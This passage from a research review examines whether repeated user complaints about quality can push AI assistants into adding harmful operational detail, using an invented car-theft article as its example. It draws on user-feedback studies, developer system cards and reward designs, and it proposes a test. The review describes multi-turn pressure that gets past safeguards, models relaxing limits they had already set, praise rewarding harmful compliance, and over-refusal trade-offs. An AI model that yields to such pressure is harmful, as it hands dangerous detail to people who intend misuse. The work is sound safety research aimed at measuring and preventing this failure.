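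Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by measuring the control in the comparisons suggested earlier. If the wording explanation is right, the reading should be lower after a complaint than after an open request for the same details. If the consistency explanation is right, the reading should change when the researchers remove the draft.

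## What is seen in deployed assistants

In all of these experiments, researchers decided what the user would say. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how people react to answers without a script, using two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, so many of its users were testing the model and did not need the answer.

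Both collections are old, so they are better evidence about users than about current assistants. The WildChat answers come from 2023 versions of GPT, and a small open model called Vicuna-13B wrote the answers in about half of the LMSYS conversations.

### How often users ask for something better

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations in full, dropped one because of a labelling error, and labelled every user message after the first. The labels were praise, four kinds of negative feedback, and no feedback. The table shows how many messages contained any feedback.

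| User message | LMSYS (74 conversations) | WildChat (34 conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. But the definition is broad. Asking the model to label an axis on a plot counts, because it implies that the first plot fell short. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out messages containing feedback, so feedback is overrepresented in them.

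The paper's figures also conflict with each other. One appendix table reports a test of an automatic labeller on fully labelled conversations, and the averages in it are possible only if about three-quarters of the messages contained no feedback. Complaints are clearly a normal part of longer conversations, but the percentages above are probably too high.

The category closest to "too vague" is "ask for clarification", where the user wants information that the answer left out. "Too short" could also fall under a second category, where the user says that the answer was wrong without saying how to fix it. Neither category separates quality feedback from a request for a particular missing fact, so we can't tell from the labels how common quality feedback is. Even with these broad categories, the annotators agreed only moderately (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

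### What users complain about and what they praise

When people complain about a model's response, they are almost always reacting to an answer rather than a refusal. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label many more conversations, then sampled 1,000 responses that came before complaints, 1,000 that came before praise and 1,000 at random from each collection. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS responses and less than 1% of the WildChat ones, with no meaningful difference between the three groups. An assistant that treated complaints as attempts to get round a refusal would therefore nearly always be wrong.

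However, the researchers found refusals by grouping similar responses, which would probably miss partial compliance. Version 1 of the car-theft article looks like an ordinary answer, and "too vague" looks like an ordinary complaint about it, even if the model left out the operational detail on purpose. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often users push for details that a model has deliberately withheld.

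Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the user messages that led to each kind of reaction. In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests. Many of the LMSYS messages that led to praise were attempts to get past safety training, and the praise encouraged the model to go further.

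Several things limit this result:

- The tool measures rude and abusive language, so a polite request for operational detail would score low.
- GPT-4o-mini was poor at recognising praise. On the fully labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. Random errors would hide a difference more often than create one, but these errors may not have been random.
- The collections differ on the quality of the praised requests. On a scale of 0 to 1, they averaged 0.181 in LMSYS, against 0.311 for random requests. In WildChat they averaged 0.331, against 0.314. Praise for bad behaviour may be much more common among people who are testing a model than among people who are using one.

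Most complaints are innocent, but a developer who trains a model to seek praise and avoid complaints could still reward harmful compliance. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had a related problem, because its reward model sometimes gave lower scores to valid refusals.

### How a complaint changes a reward model's ranking

One way to test the trade-off explanation is to show a reward model the user's complaint, and Liu and colleagues did nearly this with ordinary requests. They took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which the user had given negative feedback, and had a reward model compare answers twice, once with only the original request and once with the complaint as well.

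| Comparison | Collection | Wins without the complaint in view | Wins with it in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original model's revision against its first answer | LMSYS | 25% | 58% |
| | WildChat | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini's revision against the original model's first answer | LMSYS | 61% | 89% |
| | WildChat | 46% | 84% |

In WildChat, the reward model scored the first answer above the revision about 70% of the time when it was given only the request. When it was also given the complaint, it scored the revision higher about 70% of the time, even though the pairs of answers were the same. This is the best evidence so far for the first step of the trade-off explanation, that a complaint lowers the value of the version the user has just rejected.

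The second step is still untested because nobody scored these answers for harm. The results therefore don't show whether a complaint can outweigh a penalty for operational detail. Many of the complaints included a specific request, and a reward model ought to give a higher score to an answer that meets it. A general complaint such as "too vague" might shift the scores much less. The results also come from a single reward model built on Llama 3, which may not resemble those used to train current assistants.

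Liu and colleagues then trained small models on GPT-4o-mini's revisions. They paired each revision with the user's original request so that a model would learn to address the complaint in its first response, for example by including the extra detail that a user had asked for later.

Training on answers written with knowledge of the user's complaint helped on short questions and hurt on long, complex ones. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on the short benchmark after this training, compared with 6.38 after training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. On the harder benchmark, the scores were 23.4 and 28.0, respectively. The researchers suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

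For a dual-use request, this method could teach the assistant to start with something like version 3 of the car-theft article. Training on happy users' reactions could do the same. Checking the revisions for harm could prevent this, but Liu and colleagues were studying quality and did not include such a check.

### What OpenAI says about long conversations

Developers can see conversations that researchers cannot. OpenAI publicly discussed what happens in them in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a person to a crisis line at first, but might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long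 period.

OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this, which makes it more credible. But OpenAI gave no failure rate in the statement and didn't explain whether the cause is the number of messages, what the user says in them or the model's own earlier replies. The statement is also about people in distress, who may reveal more and more about their situation, whereas the reader of the car-theft article only keeps asking for the same thing.

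OpenAI has since claimed large improvements. According to The Decoder, the company said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging mental health conversations. That is OpenAI's own measurement, and it still leaves up to one failure in twenty on hard cases. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually.

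### Multi-turn tests at Anthropic

Developers publish more systematic results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes conversations with simulated users. Policy experts describe each user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

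The results on suicide and self-harm show the widest published gap between single messages and conversations. "API" means the model as software developers receive it, without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, has a system prompt.

| Model | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
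| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% (±14) | – |

The first two columns come from tests that use different material and different standards, so they don't prove that safety training wears off during a conversation. A single reply passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, while a conversation has to be appropriate throughout. A reply that is harmless but unhelpful to someone in distress might therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

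Some of the gap also arises because a conversation gives the model more than one chance to fail. Suppose each conversation had ten replies. If Fable 5.1 failed independently on each reply at its single-message rate of 0.7%, about 93% of conversations would pass. For only 60% to pass, the failure rate per reply would have to be 5%. Harder conversations or stricter grading could explain the difference between 0.7% and 5% as easily as a decline over time.

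The third column is more informative because only the product settings change. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's pass rate rose from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm, and from 84% to 100% on child safety. Refusals of harmless single requests rose only from 0% to 0.34% across all policy areas. Most of the studies described earlier tested models without a consumer product's system prompt, so their results may overstate how often people using the product would see the same failures. The results may be closer to what happens when another company builds an app on the model and adds no safety instructions.

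#### Too much detail without a complaint

Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and noticed that, on single requests about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related operational detail, usually in an answer meant to reduce harm. Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of these answers discouraged drug use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar tendency to give longer and more detailed answers than the company wanted in some harm-reduction contexts.

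Users got this detail without complaining. If a model's answers already tend to include too much when they are meant to be careful, a complaint that they include too little could lead the model to reveal even more. Neither document reports a test of this.

The reviewers found that, in longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. It was somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise. The demand for a more encyclopedic article is one such framing, although the simulated users had harmful aims and the reader of the car-theft article may have none.

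The same reviewers found that even where the model went further than they would have liked, it kept declining the most dangerous operational steps. In a test about covert influence campaigns, for instance, it helped with ordinary campaign messages but refused to produce the material that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. If it treated the car-theft article the same way, it might drift into version 3 but stop before version 4.

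Among Anthropic's published evaluations, that test is the closest to a revision loop. It has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, and some of the harmful work looks like routine text editing. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure, so a grader could catch a model that improved a draft without finishing it. But the simulated users gradually reveal that they intend to deceive people, which gives the model a warning that quality feedback never contains.

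Anthropic also published a summary of tests that outsiders ran on Fable 5.1 before its release. In the cybersecurity tests, the firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information through chat on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, which Anthropic guards closely, but it is weaker evidence about subjects like car theft, which have no comparable dedicated safeguards.

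### Multi-turn tests at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models scored almost perfectly on the standard set of disallowed requests, so the company began to publish results on a harder set of long conversations modelled on real use. On the new set, GPT-5's main chat model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, which OpenAI credits to its switch to safe-completion, but worse in some other categories. The new conversations were chosen for difficulty as well as length, so comparing the two sets cannot isolate the effect of length.

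OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test with automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their next request. The score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training. Attackers that react to each answer behave more like a dissatisfied reader than a fixed script does, but OpenAI does not report which of their messages only asked for a better answer.

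Another set of tests covers self-harm and violence in conversations where usually no single message reveals a harmful purpose, but the whole conversation can. Astra improved on all of them. A model that refused only in response to alarming words in the latest message could not do well on these tests, so the results count against the strongest form of the wording explanation, at least for Astra and these subjects. The skill might not transfer to quality-critique escalation, because the tests require Astra to recognise a purpose from scattered clues, and the car-theft conversation may contain none.

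## Training that scores helpfulness and harm together

When a conversation shows no sign of a harmful purpose, developers can still train a model based on what its answers contain. The several methods they have used since 2022 differ mainly in how they combine a judgment of helpfulness with a judgment of harm. How the two are combined matters for quality-critique escalation because a complaint about quality makes a safe draft look less helpful without making a riskier one safer. No published test of these methods isolates quality feedback, so the evidence in this section is indirect.

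### From flat refusals to a separate cost

The earliest of these methods trained one reward model on both kinds of preference data. Bai and colleagues found that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score. Their assistant reached the top of the harmlessness range while its helpfulness still had room to improve. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. The assistant could not learn this from their data, which showed only what to avoid.

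They also suggested that a mixed reward model may first classify the conversation and then score the reply by the standard for that type. If so, it would probably treat three complaints about an encyclopedia article as an ordinary request for help, where more detail earns a higher score.

Later that year, Anthropic trained a model without human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles. They then trained a new model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful ones. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human judgments of harm.

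This is nearly the reverse of quality-critique escalation. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the score for pure helpfulness fell. Repeated feedback about one quality reduced the other, as the trade-off explanation predicts. However, the scores came from preference models, and the researchers warn that these models are less reliable when scores are high. When they read the revisions, they found that the first removed most of the harm and later ones made less obvious improvements.

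The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made no noticeable difference for large models, which needed only an instruction to remove the harmful content. A user's complaint may not need to be accurate either, as long as it indicates how to change the answer, as "too vague" does. In the specialist tasks that Yen and colleagues tested, by contrast, an uninformed critique added nothing. Perhaps a model can already make an answer more or less specific, but can't identify which requirement it has missed.

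The training examples contained the original prompt and a revised answer, without the earlier drafts or the criticism. The new model therefore learned to write the revised answer directly, not how to respond to criticism of a draft. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) extends the loop by training two models together, one that answers and one that gives feedback, with a reward for improvement. Training only the feedback model gave worse results.

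*Safe RLHF* separates the two judgments from the start. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model *R* on the first ranking and a cost model *C* on the second, with a cost above zero meaning that an answer is harmful. The assistant's training then aims to

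maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] subject to E[*C*(*x*, *y*)] + *d* ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. A multiplier on the cost adjusts during training, rising while the average is above the limit, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight such as the 2.2 in the earlier invented example.

The researchers wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average. The average can meet the limit even when answers written after complaints are harmful. For example, 95 answers out of 100 could have a cost of −1, while the other five are harmful fourth versions of an encyclopedia article, each with a cost of +4. The average would be −0.75, which satisfies the limit when *d* is zero.

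For GPT-4, OpenAI instead combined a reward model trained only for helpfulness with a separate safety score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how researchers write statements that a grader can check, for example that an answer has a judgmental tone or contains disallowed content, and fit the safety score to them. In one simplified rule, an answer that briefly apologizes and says the model can't help scores 7, loses a point for each undesirable quality, and scores 1 if it contains disallowed content. The developer can see exactly what such a rule rewards. But this rule is for requests that deserve a flat refusal, so it doesn't fit a request for an encyclopedia article.

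Methods that add up weighted scores can be sensitive to the weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that handle both images and text. The reward adds points for safety and subtracts points for refusing harmless requests. When the two weights were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers fixed this by making the safety weight much larger.

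### How safe-completion works

*Safe-completion*, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of harm and consults the policy before answering. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. The assistant then learns to produce the remaining answers, and the reasoning behind them, from the prompt alone.

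The examples teach three kinds of response:

- **A direct answer**, when the request is harmless.
- **A safe-completion**, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it outright.
- **A refusal with redirection**, which gives a short reason and suggests alternatives, when the model cannot safely fulfil any part of the request.

Version 1 of the car-theft article is a response of the second kind.

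OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The old policy depended on whether the prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new one depends on whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. An answer can do that by giving a procedure, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data or supplying ideas. Version 4 clearly crosses this threshold, and three complaints about quality do not change the threshold.

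In the second stage, each answer *i* receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

An answer that fully follows the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a score in between. An answer scores high on helpfulness if it does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. *Direct helpfulness* means doing what the user asked. *Indirect helpfulness* means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example with relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

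The reward is zero if either score is zero, so a model can't make up for a severe violation by being extremely useful, and a safe but useless answer earns little. When a full answer would violate the policy, the model can still earn a high reward by helping indirectly. Explicitly rewarding these limited answers is an improvement over earlier reward models, which often scored partial compliance below flat refusal.

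### What OpenAI's comparisons found

The two fireworks prompts show the problem that safe-completion is meant to solve, since o3 answered the technical one and refused the blunt one. Given the technical prompt, GPT-5 withheld the requested values and explained why. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. In its reasoning, GPT-5 described this response as a polite refusal. The example therefore shows that the model can redirect a user well, but not that it can write a long article while leaving out the operational detail.

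Yuan and colleagues then compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. The two models in the controlled pair used a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

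In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled pair showed no overall gain on malicious prompts, much of the 10-point gain probably came from other differences between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

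In the controlled pair, average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The average covers only safe answers. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that adds safety education scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. The whole gain could therefore come from better refusals rather than from help with malicious requests.

One exception was malicious prompts about illegal activity, on which the controlled model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. A small loss of safety here is not surprising, because a model that tries to find something safe to tell the user has more opportunities to say too much than one that simply declines.

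When models with safe-completion training gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the gap would be wider as a share of all answers. But the controlled models were equally safe on this set, and safe-completion training raised only helpfulness, by about half a point. The change in safety training therefore can't explain all of the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

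Making failures less severe matters in a revision loop. An assistant that gives in to a third complaint does much less harm by naming a piece of equipment than by writing out the procedure.

Yuan and colleagues also had people rate answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and used their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy.

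| Reviewers' judgment | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Ties make up the rest of the second row. The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the models with safe-completion training. Still, they rated about one in ten of these models' answers unsafe or borderline unsafe.

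### What a complaint does to the product

The table applies the product rule to the invented example from earlier, to show how the rule responds to quality feedback. The helpfulness scores and the cuts after complaints (to 0.3, then to 0.1) are the same, but the four versions now have safety scores of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The last four columns give the reward *h* × *s*, with the highest in bold.

| Answer | Helpfulness at first | Safety | First request | After one complaint | After two | After three |
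| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 0.50 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Version 2 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | **0.35** | **0.15** | 0.05 |
| Version 3 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Version 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first request, version 1 gets a reward of 0.50 and version 2 gets 0.35. After a single complaint, version 1's reward drops to 0.30, while version 2's stays at 0.35. Under the formula for how rewards shape an assistant, with β at 0.1 and no initial preference between the two versions, the assistant would choose version 2 about 18% of the time on the first request and 62% of the time after the complaint.

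The rule does prevent the worst outcomes. Version 3 won after two complaints under the weighted sum, but here it never wins, and version 4 scores zero no matter how annoyed the user becomes. But after three complaints, version 1 leads version 3 by only 0.10 to 0.085. If the complaints had cut version 1's helpfulness to 0.08 instead of 0.1, version 3 would have won.

Partial safety scores make this possible. If every violation scored zero, no number of complaints could make version 3 the best choice. But partial scores also reward minor violations more than severe ones, which may be part of why the model's failures became milder.

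#### A stricter safety score

One fix is to lower version 2's safety score. After the first complaint, version 1's combined score is 0.30, so version 2 scores lower overall if its safety score is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With a safety score of 0.4, version 2's combined score is 0.28, and the model stays with version 1.

This repair works for only one complaint. When the user complains about version 1 again, its reward drops to 0.10, and version 2 gets the higher reward unless its safety score is below about 0.14. A grader that scored it that low would be treating it as almost a severe violation, although it is probably an acceptable article. With such a grader, a student who only needed another page would keep getting the same short overview.

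A stricter score also relies more on the grader. *ShallowDefend* (2026) objects that when a harm judge supplies the reward, the judge's errors enter the training and the model can learn to exploit them. It instead rewards the model for correctly classifying conversations with known labels. That would be difficult here because the student and the thief can have the same conversation.

#### Credit for explaining the limit

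The other repair uses indirect helpfulness. Suppose the model responds to the first complaint by keeping version 1, explaining that it left out working methods because they could help someone steal a car, and offering to add sections on law, insurance and the history of locks. This answer has a safety score of 1, so it earns a higher reward than version 2 if its helpfulness is above 0.35. The model earns even more if it writes those sections instead of offering to. The harmless expansion in the earlier example had a helpfulness of 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.60, more than version 1 earned on the first request.

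This seems the better repair, because it gives the model something useful to do without treating version 2 as worse than it is. Its advantage depends on how the helpfulness grader scores responses when the user is dissatisfied, and disappears if a complaint lowers the score for an explanation as much as the score for the draft. The grader would need to judge whether the offer serves the user's goal, not whether the user seems pleased. It should also mark down an assistant that repeats the same explanation three times and never writes the section on insurance.

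Both repairs rely on the safety grader to recognise a safe general answer. That is not guaranteed, since *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that models can give unsafe answers even at an abstract level.

### Whether the tests included later turns

In safe-completion training, both reward models score an answer using the prompt and the assistant's final response. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether "prompt" includes the earlier turns of a conversation. Their instructions to the evaluation graders refer to a "user-assistant conversation", so the graders could handle several turns. But those grading helpfulness and severity judge only the last response, and Yuan and colleagues do not break down any result by the number of turns. Their worked example from the first stage of training has a single user message. Some of the 9,000 prompts may have come from longer conversations, and a few may have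 been complaints, but the published results don't show how the models handled them.

The intent grader creates another problem because it classifies the user's last message. If that message is "this is too vague", the grader would probably label it benign, even when given the rest of the conversation. A dangerous version 3 would then count as a failure on a benign prompt, and a developer who looked only for failures on dual-use prompts would miss it.

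Judging the last response works well when the assistant rewrites the whole article, since each version contains everything the user has. It works less well when the assistant sends only the new paragraphs, because each addition could be acceptable while together they amount to a set of instructions. *TRACE* (2026) makes the same general point, that a conversation can be unsafe even when each turn is safe.

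Some newer methods train on the whole conversation. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores helpfulness and safety at every turn, using the full dialogue. It runs the same conversation several times and gives more weight to the turns where the safety scores vary most. In the car-theft conversation, version 3 might get the most weight if the model added operational detail there in only some runs. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains on multi-turn feedback and examines whether safety learned from single turns fails as the context grows. Both papers are about models that handle images as well as text.

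### Automated training against user pressure

Two projects from 2026 used AI agents to design safety training, and both included conversations in which a user pushes back. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts with one example of a failure, invents variations on it and fine-tunes the model to avoid them. The agent also creates harmless counterparts for every type of bad case, so that the model does not learn to be defensive about everything.

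One of the failures was *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user too readily. In most of the training examples, the user rejected the model's correct answer, and the model had to keep to it. In the harmless counterparts, the model's first answer was wrong, and it had to accept the user's objection.

On types of conversation the agent had kept out of training, the resulting version of Qwen-2.5-7B failed 5.3% of the time and was too defensive 1.1% of the time. Its failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. Llama 3.1 improved much less, by a little over 2 percentage points on A3's own test, because the agent had to use 85% of the training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

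This is encouraging because the conversation resembles quality feedback, in which a user is dissatisfied with a good answer and the model has to decide whether to give way. But an article can always be longer, so the model has no equivalent of the correct answer to a factual question to keep to. The A3 training against harmful requests used single messages, so the project never combined a dissatisfied user with potentially harmful detail.

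The same design could combine them. The bad cases would be complaints about an article on car theft, and the harmless counterparts would be identical complaints about an article on, say, the history of the bicycle. The model would have to learn to expand both articles but add technical details freely only to the one about bicycles.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen (not the Chen who led the experiments on code), Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents more freedom. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, one at a time. Each method was scored on several tests by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so, like the product of helpfulness and safety, it drops to zero if even one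 test shows no improvement.

The best methods closed 67% of the gap for disguised harmful requests, but only 26% for sycophancy. Another model then audited the results in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The leading method also beat the untrained model on a separate sycophancy test in which the user repeatedly pushed back.

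Multi-turn behaviour did improve, but these audits provide little evidence about quality-critique escalation. To test harmful requests, Chen and colleagues instructed the auditor to send one clearly harmful request in disguise, which a user who only wants a better encyclopedia article never does. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation.

The training may also have made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores for this fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including disguised harmful requests. Each drop was within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. A model that follows instructions less well may also respond worse when someone honestly asks for a longer article.

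In a final experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent had optimised for the same audit that produced these figures, so 65% is probably too high. But the result suggests that a few thousand well-chosen conversations can noticeably change how a large model behaves, and a developer could write that many complaints about encyclopedia articles quite cheaply.

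## Testing and checking each revision

A developer who trains an assistant on complaint conversations still has to test whether the training worked. The closest published tests use single prompts, so they measure how a model handles a dual-use request at the start of a conversation, but not how a complaint changes the answer.

### One task, three intentions

*OpenSafeIntent*, from July 2026, contains 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious request for the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had Sonnet 4.6 grade every answer for helpfulness and harm. They also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by approach.

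| How the model answered | Share of answers | Of these, unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level discussion of the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| A direct answer to the request | 22% | 52% |

Refusals make up the rest. High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, because an answer without steps can still reveal a weak point or explain why a method works. This counts against version 1 of the car-theft article, which is a broad overview. But the models chose their own approach, and they may have used general terms mostly for the riskiest prompts, so the table doesn't show that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous. The low figure for safer versions of the task may also partly reflect the choice of prompts, since some are easier to turn into something safe. That figure still suggests that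 a concrete section on protecting a car is a better response to "too vague" than more generalities about stealing one.

Models were also less consistently safe when asked for explanations than when asked for plans and procedures. An encyclopedia article is an explanation, so a model may be less careful when writing one than when openly asked for steps.

On average, a model answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in 53% of the sets and unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, some answers were safe and others were not. This suggests that small changes in wording matter a lot, though chance could explain some of the mixed sets. Most of the models ran with their default randomness, and Larsen's results show that a model's answers can change even when the wording stays the same.

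The researchers then returned to the dual-use prompts that had led to unsafe answers. They showed each model the prompt alone and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. A model that chose the unrestricted answer had failed to recognize that limits applied, while one that chose either of the others could recognize the limits but had not kept to them. Both failures were common, and the mix varied widely, even between models with similar overall safety. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind.

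The two failures need different remedies. If a model can identify the limits but doesn't keep to them, a developer can have the same model check each draft before the user sees it. That check will probably miss the problem if the model can't identify the limits. The experiment may make the first failure look more common than it is, because offering "limited answer" as an option hints that limits might apply.

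Automatic graders can underrate harm, which affects both this benchmark and any check on revisions. On dual-use prompts, Sonnet 4.6's harm scores averaged 0.71 points below those of human raters on a scale from 0 to 3. On harmless and malicious prompts, the gap was only 0.08. The comparison covers 120 prompts answered by one model, but it suggests that the grader is too lenient on the kind of text that version 3 contains.

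### A test that isolates quality feedback

An experimenter could combine the comparisons suggested earlier into one test that seeks the same information in four ways.

| Condition | What the user does |
| --- | --- |
| Direct request | Asks in one message for an article with the kind of detail in version 4 |
| Quality feedback | Asks for an overview, then complains three times about its length, vagueness or depth |
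| Neutral turns | Asks for an overview, then asks three times for it again in different words |
| Separate attempts | Asks for an overview in four new conversations |

The outcome is the harm of the final answer, scored by graders who see neither the earlier turns nor the condition. A refusal counts as no harm. If *h*ᵢ is the average harm for article *i* over repeated runs, the effect of feedback compared with neutral turns is

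(1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ,feedback − *h*ᵢ,neutral)

across *n* articles. The other comparisons work in the same way.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback causes more harm than neutral turns, and the direct request causes at least as much as feedback | Trade-off |
| Feedback causes more harm than neutral turns, but the direct request causes much less than feedback | Wording |
| Feedback and neutral turns cause similar harm, and both cause more than separate attempts | Consistency |
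| Feedback, neutral turns and separate attempts have the same average, and the worst of four answers is about equally bad in each | Repeated chances |

Real results could fail to match any single row. If feedback led to more harm than neutral turns did, and neutral turns led to more than separate attempts did, then both the earlier drafts and the feedback would contribute to the harm.

An experimenter needs the direct request even to test only whether complaints do damage. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* would have reached a different conclusion for five of the nine models if its only baseline had been the harmless earlier question, which itself lowered compliance. The paper also found that the effect varied much more between requests than between repeated runs of one request, so an experimenter should add articles before adding runs. With 60 articles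 and ten runs, the four conditions would take 7,800 answers per model.

The neutral turns keep conversation length from distorting the result. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe a public dataset in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. A program could therefore identify all the attacks just by counting turns. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a baseline similar to the separate attempts, in which the experimenters sent each unaltered request 100 times.

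A model could get a perfect score by returning version 1 every time. The test therefore also needs to score quality and include the same complaints about harmless articles, such as one on the history of the bicycle.

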